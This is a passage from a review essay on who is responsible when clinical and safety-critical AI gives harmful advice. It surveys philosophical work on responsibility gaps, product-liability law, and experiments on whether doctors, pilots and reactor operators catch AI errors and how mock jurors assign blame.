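A doctor who follows the AI's advice guides the treatment in this sense, because they can refuse to give more fluid if they notice it in the patient's lungs. But the doctor does not guide how the software interprets the data. Habli and colleagues give the example of a wildly abnormal blood result, which a doctor might ignore because someone may have mishandled the sample. The software might treat the result as accurate, and the doctor might never learn that it had affected the dose. The doctor knows how extra fluid can affect a patient but does not know why the software recommended it for this one.

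The developer had much more control over the software. It chose the training data, features and scoring, and should have known that hospital records omit some of the fluid a patient loses. But it did not write the rule that produced the recommendation, never saw the patient and could not stop the infusion.

A safety engineer can identify fluid overload as a hazard and ask for a limit on doses, but does not treat patients and may be unable to estimate well how many bad recommendations doctors will catch. The engineer's power to delay or restrict the software also depends on the employer.

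The hospital decides whether to buy the software, how to train people to use it and how many patients each doctor looks after. It also knows its patients better than the developer does, but it may know little about how the software works and does not control individual recommendations. Habli and colleagues mention the debate about how to balance accountability between clinicians and the organisations they work for, but do not examine the hospital's position in detail.

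Habli and colleagues conclude that none of these people "robustly" meets the two conditions for the system's decisions. All four had some control and some knowledge, and each made decisions that others can ask them to defend, but none controlled or fully understood the step from this patient's data to this dose. Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers to be part of any assessment of who is accountable. They also think the traditional idea of moral responsibility needs updating, though they do not set out a replacement.

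They explain why this matters to patients, who tend to trust that their doctor means them well. Software has no goodwill, and if the doctor could not properly assess its advice, the patient can reasonably ask why the doctor followed it.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term and began with how people divide responsibility for ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, we hold the user responsible. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. The instructions, whether written or just generally understood, tell the user what the product will do, and so transfer control of it from the manufacturer to the user. Nobody can write such instructions for a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. The argument runs roughly as follows:

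1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation, because its behaviour depends on its training and on its experience in use.
3. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because the machine has more information or works too fast.
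4. So when such machines cause harm, there are cases in which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.
5. Society cannot do without these machines, so it has to deal with this gap.

The argument also depends on the premise that the machine itself is not responsible, which most philosophers accept. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI system is not responsible because it cannot choose to act differently.

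Premise 2 is most convincing for machines that keep learning in use. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. But most proposals for aviation and nuclear power would freeze the network before anyone relied on it, so the manufacturer could test the version that goes into service. The manufacturer can estimate how often the network will miss a glider in given conditions, even though nobody can predict its answer for every image.

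Matthias argues in a footnote that such statistics do not answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform almost optimally is no guarantee against errors. This seems too strict. A drunk driver cannot predict whether they will hit a pedestrian, or which one, but they know about the risk and choose to drive. A company that installs a network knowing that it misses 1 glider in 20 has also chosen to take a risk. Whether it deserves blame depends on whether the risk was justified, which it may well have been if pilots alone miss far more gliders.

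Statistics help only with risks that somebody has measured. If the network fails in conditions that nobody had thought of, and nobody was careless in overlooking them, then everyone is excused under premise 1. The gap is therefore most plausible where the evidence of safety is weakest, which is one reason the strain on accountability is so hard to separate from the strain on assurance.

Premise 5 has not held in the nuclear industry. Matthias listed a nuclear plant's control computer among the systems a person could not supervise in real time, and thought it unrealistic to do without learning machines. More than twenty years later, commercial reactors still run without learned controllers.

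### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The examples in this table apply their definitions to safety-critical systems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A network misses a glider in conditions that no careful developer would have tested |
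| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for a decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software advised more fluid |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A regulator approves a system using test results that the supplier keeps secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | An engineer thinks only about accuracy and assumes that safety is someone else's job |

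They use "moral accountability" more narrowly than Habli and colleagues do, for the duty to explain oneself and not for blame.

The gaps have different causes, so closing one can leave the others open. If the software showed why it had recommended more fluid, the doctor could explain the treatment better, but there might still be nobody to blame for a bad outcome. If the supplier published its test results, citizens could question the regulator's decision, but a tired doctor would not gain any time to question the software's advice.

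Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reject the idea that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large organisations can cause harm through many small decisions, none of them bad enough to justify blaming the person who made it. Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands". AI adds more contributors, such as the companies that supply the data and the software, and its opacity gives each contributor a better excuse.

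They worry that people who can usually avoid blame will have less reason to be careful, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated. As a remedy, they propose "meaningful human control", designing the whole system, including its people and institutions, to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. They only sketch how this would work.

### Doubts about the gap

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist and, if so, whether they matter. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology does not create one, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. People do adapt how they assign responsibility, as they did when autopilots became common. But the result may not be fair, since a hospital could adapt to AI by always blaming the nurse.

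Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but does not think they are a serious problem. Champagne describes and criticises this view in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025). Königs holds that a manufacturer, programmer or operator whose carelessness or malice leads to harm is still blameworthy, however autonomous the machine is, so a gap can arise only if everyone behaved properly. If he is right, the prospect of blame still gives companies a reason to be careful.

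Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is by definition a problem, just as a calamity is, and that someone should answer for a robot's actions because people built it. But Champagne also thinks that only a machine with something like free will can create a gap. A frozen network that detects gliders has nothing like free will, and its developer's choices clearly helped to cause its behaviour. By this standard, the systems that regulators are now considering would not create a gap.

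According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI with bridges in 2016. Bridges occasionally collapse even when engineers have taken every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers reduced failures as far as the technology allows and kept the risk to each person to a minimum. This standard is stricter than ALARP, which also takes cost into account.

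Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while nobody has settled what it means for AI. This seems right, and it makes accountability depend partly on safety assurance. After a bridge collapses, an investigator can ask whether the designer followed good practice. Neural networks have little settled practice, so an investigator would struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Better standards would establish what each person should have done, which would narrow the culpability gap even if networks stayed just as opaque.

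Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and the person who chooses has to live with that. If a machine decided which of two patients got the last intensive-care bed, no doctor would have to carry the guilt. The families might still want an explanation from a person, though. The argument also does not extend to ordinary errors, such as failing to warn a pilot of a glider, because deciding whether to give the warning is not a tragic choice.

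### Accepting responsibility and sharing it

In earlier work, Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued for another approach, in which a person volunteers in advance to take the blame for what a machine does. A hospital's medical director could do this before doctors started using the sepsis software, much as a captain accepts command before a flight. The director would then have a strong personal reason to demand good evidence that it was safe.

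But accepting blame would not give the director any more control over the software. The promise could create a duty to explain, apologise and compensate, but it probably could not make the director guilty of an error they had no way to prevent. The promise also has to be voluntary, which it is not when a junior doctor must accept the terms to keep their job.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people. The argument is about answerability, the duty to explain one's conduct to the people it harmed. Kiener holds that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be disrespectful for the driver to shrug and walk away. The child's parents can demand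 to hear what happened and what precautions the driver took, even if the driver can only say that they did their best.

With a self-driving lorry, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users might all be answerable in this way. Something similar already happens after aviation accidents, when investigators expect manufacturers, airlines and regulators to explain what they did. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame.

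Kiener's argument is compatible with a culpability gap, because a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. Other philosophers deny that the lorry driver is morally answerable, and Kiener does not claim to have a conclusive argument against them.

Smith and colleagues argue that developers should share moral responsibility with clinicians. In their view, a person is responsible for a consequence if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Nobody forces a company to sell medical software, so the company acts voluntarily. A doctor may have less choice about using the software if a national body has endorsed it, the hospital has paid for it and the doctor's insurer expects doctors to use it.

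Smith and colleagues use a real model that predicted deaths from pneumonia to show what a developer could foresee. The model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because doctors treated them aggressively in intensive care. No hospital used the model, but one that did might have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. A doctor should catch such an error, and the developer should foresee that a busy doctor might miss it. Smith and colleagues think the doctor and the developer could both be responsible.

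They argue that the company remains responsible even if it warns doctors to check the output, because it markets the software as able to do things that doctors cannot. They call the software's errors "foreseeably unforeseeable" because the company knows that some will happen but cannot know which ones.

This is probably the best answer to Matthias, since it identifies responsible people without weakening the conditions for responsibility. It works less well if the company tested thoroughly, was open about the software's limits and still missed a fault that no reasonable developer would have found. It also leaves open how to divide the responsibility. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace a bad recommendation to a particular employee, so they would treat the company as a group and concentrate on compensation and prevention. That may be good policy, but a patient's family would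 not learn who was at fault.

### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had only limited control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

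One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light went out when the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it did, so the operators thought the valve was shut. Another instrument seemed to show too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators' actions were the main reason the accident became serious, but it also criticised their training, their procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

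Her other case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning later stopped because the measured speed was too low for the system to treat as valid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of the situation.

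The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, so some criticism of them may be fair. But other people also had relevant control and knowledge, including those who chose a light that showed the command rather than the valve's position, and those who decided how much practice airline pilots would get at flying by hand at high altitude. In a true responsibility gap, nobody would meet the conditions for blame. In these cases several people plausibly met them at least in part, so the problem was mainly that blame was poorly divided among them.

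Neither accident involved machine learning, so AI did not create this problem, but it could make it worse. Investigators could establish how the light at Three Mile Island worked and who had designed it. They might not be able to find out why a network misread an image, and the nearest operator's mistake would then be the only one anyone could easily describe. A real responsibility gap can also lead to misplaced blame, because people who want someone to blame may settle for whoever was closest.

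Lawton and colleagues make a related argument about law, warning that a clinician could become a "liability sink" who absorbs legal liability for an AI's recommendation without having had much influence over it. In England, a patient who sues the software company has to prove that the product was defective, which can require expensive expert evidence. Product liability law there dates from 1987 and does not appear to cover software sold without hardware. It is easier to sue the doctor for negligence. The hospital normally pays, but the claim still depends on finding the doctor at fault, which can harm the doctor's career and mental health.

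Lawton and colleagues base this on legal reasoning, not on a count of cases, and the doctor may not always be so easy to hold liable. Under the Bolam test, a doctor who follows software that a responsible body of colleagues also follows may not be negligent. The patient would then need a claim against the hospital or the software company, and if that failed, nobody would pay compensation. English law could therefore make the doctor a liability sink in some cases and leave nobody liable in others.

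They also suggest changing the software. For a patient with diabetes, for example, it could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin. The doctor and patient would then decide together. This would restore some of the doctor's control and understanding, although an opaque prediction can mislead a doctor as easily as an opaque recommendation.

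### Tracing responsibility

Habli and other researchers at the University of York have since tried to make these disputes more precise. Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses in which someone can be responsible. The last column of the table shows how each sense applies when a patient receives too much fluid on an AI's advice.

| Sense | What it requires | Too much fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm | The doctor, the developer, the hospital and the software |
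| Role | Having tasks or duties that come with a role | The doctor has to check the advice and the developer has to test the software; the software has a task but no duties |
| Legal liability | For negligence, breaching a duty of care and thereby causing harm that the duty covers | Possibly the doctor, hospital or developer, never the software |
| Moral | Causing the harm voluntarily when the consequences were foreseeable and, for blame, also falling short of a moral duty or standard of care | Any person or organisation that meets all of these requirements |

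An investigator can work down the table, and each step leaves fewer people who might be responsible. Many people help cause an accident, but fewer have a duty to prevent it, and fewer still fail in that duty when they could have acted differently.

Porter and colleagues also distinguish between an AI's outputs, people's decisions and the eventual harm. This distinction helps to interpret Habli and colleagues' 2020 findings. Perhaps nobody is responsible for the AI's recommendation itself, but someone could still be responsible for the harm because they bought the software without testing it on local patients, or gave a doctor so many patients that the doctor could not check its advice properly.

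Investigators can miss a company's failures if they look only at the person closest to an accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent, but argue that the company had also failed to build in enough safeguards and to establish a good safety culture.

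Their most practical idea is that a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. A duty to check every recommendation fails this test if the doctor has no time and the software gives no reasons. A hospital can discover this by examining the doctor's job before anyone is injured. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) provides a similar analysis for an AI that predicts which other illnesses people with diabetes may develop, modelling who is responsible for what, including the tasks and resources involved.

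The York researchers now put more emphasis on tracing responsibility to people than on cases where nobody qualifies as responsible. Porter and colleagues write that responsibility for AI must trace back to people and institutions unless we allow it to "simply evaporate". However, our dislike of this outcome does not show that it never happens. Their method can reveal blameworthy people whom an investigation overlooked, but it cannot guarantee that someone is always to blame.

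### What the law can change

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product even if it comes without hardware. Courts can consider a system's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive should make European doctors less likely to become liability sinks, because patients will have a more realistic claim against the manufacturer. Doctors in England will not benefit in the same way. In the United States, Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) found the case law on medical software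 inconsistent, and thought this could lead patients to sue clinicians and hospitals instead.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless, much as nuclear operators already are. Such rules deal with compensation and give companies a financial reason to prevent harm, but under these rules alone, a doctor still has no explanation for a recommendation and a family still does not know whether anyone acted wrongly.

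### From argument to industry behaviour

Conceptual arguments can show that a way of assigning blame is unfair, or that two positions are incompatible. They can also show which facts matter, such as whether a network keeps learning or whether a doctor has time to check the network's advice. If nobody could properly answer for a system's failures, a company would have a good moral reason not to use it. But this does not show that any company held back for that reason. Managers may have been worried about cost, or may never have thought about moral accountability.

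Smith and colleagues think that an unfair share of responsibility might lead clinicians to reject AI entirely, and Lawton and colleagues expect that many could turn it off. Both predictions are plausible, but so far American doctors have reported using more AI, although much of it may have little influence on treatment.

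## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors and whom others blame

A person who supervises an AI is supposed to catch its mistakes and answer for the ones that get through. Experiments on whether people can do this have involved doctors far more than pilots or reactor operators. They mostly use written cases or simulators, because treating real patients on advice known to be dangerous would be unethical.

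### Doctors who receive bad advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports the most realistic test so far of whether doctors can stop bad AI advice on treating sepsis. In a mock intensive-care ward, 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors examined each patient and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could change their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

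The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves and made two of them dangerous by advising far too much or too little of a treatment. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which describes the same ward, reports that other doctors in a pilot test agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93 per cent of the time.

Doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the dangerous recommendations. The figure rises to 92 per cent if we include doctors who asked for a senior opinion and assume the senior doctor would have spotted the danger. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70 against 28 per cent), so a hospital that relied on this safeguard would need someone for them to ask at night. Two doctors, both junior, gave in when the nurse followed a script arguing for the dangerous dose.

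The conditions made errors fairly easy to catch. The bad doses were extreme, a third of the recommendations were dangerous, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients.

The doctors would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. If only 2 per cent of a real system's recommendations were dangerous and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 dangerous ones and about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only about one intervention in 18 would prevent a dangerous dose. Some of the others might improve the treatment, since a safe dose isn't always the best one. But a doctor who keeps overruling good advice could well become less willing to overrule any.

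Doctors can also improve on poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment of 6,928 patients. The AI improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed it. Those who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the best treatment 42.9 per cent of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment. However, comparing the physicians' choices with always following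 the AI does not show that they did better than they would have without it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

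| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results clearly show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. The bad suggestions probably don't account for the whole difference, because good suggestions would also have raised the scores in the middle column. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training was strongly protective, though it tested only 20 radiology residents, who read descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves.

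The intensive-care doctors may have done so much better because they had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, and because the dangerous doses were far from anything they would normally prescribe. A mammogram rating that is wrong by a category or two looks much more reasonable.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, gives some reason to doubt that doctors will learn from experience when to distrust an AI system. Physicians treated simulated patients with an effective drug, and an AI wrongly classified some of the patients as highly sensitive to it. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them. Their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought the system was made no detectable difference. If asked, these physicians would probably have told a hospital that the classification worked.

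### Whether explanations help

Doctors and regulators often ask for explainable AI, which gives reasons for its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how such explanations affect prescribing, using the AI Clinician. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each prescribed doses for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the patient features that had most influenced its recommendation.

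Compared with no advice, seeing the AI's recommended doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, or 85 when the recommendation came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses also shifted by about the same amount with and without an explanation. Showing doctors what other doctors had chosen had no statistically significant effect. How useful doctors found the explanations didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't learn how explanations affect prescribing by asking its doctors whether they are useful. Because nobody knows the right doses for these patients, the experiment measured how much the AI influenced doctors, not whether it improved their decisions.

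The harm from bad advice is easier to measure in diagnosis because there are right answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked clinicians to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the 457 clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

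University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some clinicians saw explanations showing that the biased model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations did not restore their accuracy, and the clinicians mostly failed to use this evidence of the error. To use it, they would have had to study the explanation closely, know what a sensible one would look like, and distrust a system that was often right.

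Doctors may not study an AI's explanation closely even when they suspect a problem. In the simulated ward, eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI's screen 37 per cent more often when its advice was dangerous, but they did not look more at the explanations. They also did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised the bad doses from their own knowledge.

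More recent evidence on medical images is similar. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time when working alone, 87.7 per cent with AI, and 88.5 per cent with AI and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the gain from AI may have come from taking a second look.

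Nagendran and colleagues used a very basic kind of explanation, and better ones may do more.

### Noticing in time

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and act in time. Adelard divides this into stages, from a vague concern that "something may be wrong" to confirming the error, finding its cause and stopping further harm. The first stage depends heavily on the operator's experience.

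Suppose a learned controller lets the temperature in a reactor creep up so that it will reach a dangerous level in ten minutes. If the operator notices after six minutes and needs five more to diagnose and correct the problem, supervision fails, although the operator may have done nothing wrong. The operator would notice a faster rise more easily but have less time to correct it, and might mistake a slower rise for normal variation despite having more time.

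*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* examines this trade-off in a driving simulator. The automation fails without an alarm, and the driver has to notice and steer. The researchers grade each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. A similar measure would be useful in a safety case for AI, because the developer would have to compare the time available with the time people take to respond.

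The doctors in the simulated ward had about seven minutes per patient and no pressure to hurry, whereas the collision warning in the earlier example would give a pilot less than 25 seconds to respond. A runtime monitor could react faster, but only to dangers its designers had defined.

Adelard thinks the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites is for a person to approve all or most of the AI's important decisions. This works for planning an inspection, but probably not for a system that makes decisions quickly or processes large volumes of data. With a highly autonomous system, people may be able to do little more than read logs and check the system periodically, which can reveal a pattern of errors but usually can't prevent the first error.

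### Pilots, controllers and reactor operators

There is less evidence from outside medicine, and it is less discouraging. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose alternative airports during three simulated flights. On the third flight, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. For half of the pilots, the software recommended Hanover, a normal alternative with good transport links to Hamburg. But the software did not take traffic into account. Other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which filled up in the real incident behind this scenario.

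All 16 pilots who received recommendations also looked at airports they had thought of themselves, for example by asking which ones the airline preferred. However, considering other airports does not guarantee a better choice.

The researchers also tested software that continuously pointed out possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. They concluded that this helped pilots think beyond the software's limits, and that pilots decided faster when they also received recommendations. But only eight pilots tried each version, and the researchers had told every pilot that the AI ignored anything missing from its table, which was a strong hint to think about traffic. The recommendations also came from a hand-tuned formula, not machine learning.

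Airlines have two pilots in the cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes, but this may help less against automation bias. *Check the box!* summarises earlier flight-simulator experiments in which crews were as susceptible to it as people deciding alone. If both pilots trust the same display, the second is not an independent check. Participants did better when researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

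Much less is known about air traffic controllers, partly because professionals are hard to recruit. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, for example, used 204 Australian undergraduates to study what happens when people take back control of simulated traffic. Students can help establish how attention works, but they lack a controller's training and habits. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* explores a possible remedy for passive monitoring, which is to adapt the level of automation to the controller's brain activity.

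Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the well-known "lumberjack" model in nuclear power and did not find the trade-off it predicts. Under this model, more automation improves routine work but makes people perform worse when the automation fails, as a taller tree falls harder. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. Their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening in the plant, improved as automation increased, and the expected drop in performance after failures did not appear.

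This is good evidence that automation does not always make operators lose track of a plant. However, other researchers have questioned whether the experiment tested what happens when the automation suddenly stops working. The automation also helped crews carry out written procedures, so operators could know what it was supposed to do next. They would have no such procedures for a neural network that had learned its own way to control the reactor.

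The clinical results therefore apply only partly to pilots and reactor operators. They show that bad advice can mislead experienced professionals, and there is no obvious reason why these groups would be immune. The size of the effect would probably differ, though. Pilots and operators practise for failures in simulators and follow strict procedures, which should help them. But they often have less time, and an approved system would make mistakes far less often than the AIs in these experiments, where about a third of the suggestions were wrong. Staying alert is harder when errors are so rare that a person may never see one in a whole career.

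### Loss of skill

Supervision also depends on people keeping the skills to do the job themselves. In a 2025 observational study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland, some before and some after the centres started using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before to 22.4 per cent after.

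If the AI caused this, doctors who had worked with it for only a few months were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study did not randomize doctors or patients, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have had a heavier workload in the second. The study justifies a controlled trial but does not settle whether AI erodes skill.

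The study measured doctors' performance with the AI off, so the result also doesn't mean that patients are worse off with AI. But if a hospital's safety case relies on doctors as a backup for the AI, the hospital would need to test them without it, just as airlines test pilots on failures they rarely meet on real flights.

Pilots have relied on autopilots for decades. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, a 2024 paper, says autopilots have made flying safer by reducing fatigue, but that automation can change where people look and how often they cross-check information. The paper also asks whether AI could erode people's skills without their noticing. This seems plausible, because someone who always works with a good assistant gets good results and so has little reason to suspect that their own skills have declined.

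### When people and AI do better together

A human supervisor makes the system safer only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

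This makes sense, because someone who is better at a task than the AI can usually tell which advice to reject. In the complex sepsis cases, for example, the AI was weak and physicians improved on its advice. By contrast, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model scored higher by itself. The physicians must have ignored or overruled some of its better answers. Current models are far stronger, so people rejecting good advice may now be a more common problem than the AI errors that supervision is supposed to catch.

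The way people use the AI also matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, reviews later trials and suggests that language models help physicians more when the physicians are trained in AI or follow a workflow designed for collaboration. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that directs pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without showing them its estimate of how likely a tumour is. Its designers set it to flag too many areas rather than too few. The software does the tedious searching, and the pathologist judges each area independently.

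Another method is to show the advice only after the person has made an initial decision, as researchers proposed for the AI Clinician. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of intervention reduces overreliance but that people dislike using it.

### What mock jurors think of the doctor

If a doctor overrules an AI and the patient is harmed, a jury may hold that against the doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

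The AI's answer changed how people judged the radiologist, even though the radiologist made the same mistake each time. People judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told about the AI's errors. Among participants who learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing, only a third sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding.

The researchers then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected whether people sided with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a similar brain scan on which the AI had correctly found bleeding. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's answer, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had first read it without the AI and then again with it. Participants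 seem to have given credit for independent judgement, even though it led to the same mistake. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output may therefore reduce both overreliance and blame. But a hospital could adopt this practice mainly for legal protection and have radiologists rush through the first reading.

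An AI that advises on treatment may recommend something unusual. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had treated a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and had given either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high. The treatment always harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

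| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group, doctors got the lowest rating for giving the unusual dose against the AI's advice. The AI's support for that dose raised the average American rating by 1.22 points in 2020 but by only 0.42 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed as AI became more familiar, or the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference in ratings between accepting and rejecting the advice, because the doctor had to depart from either the AI or normal practice.

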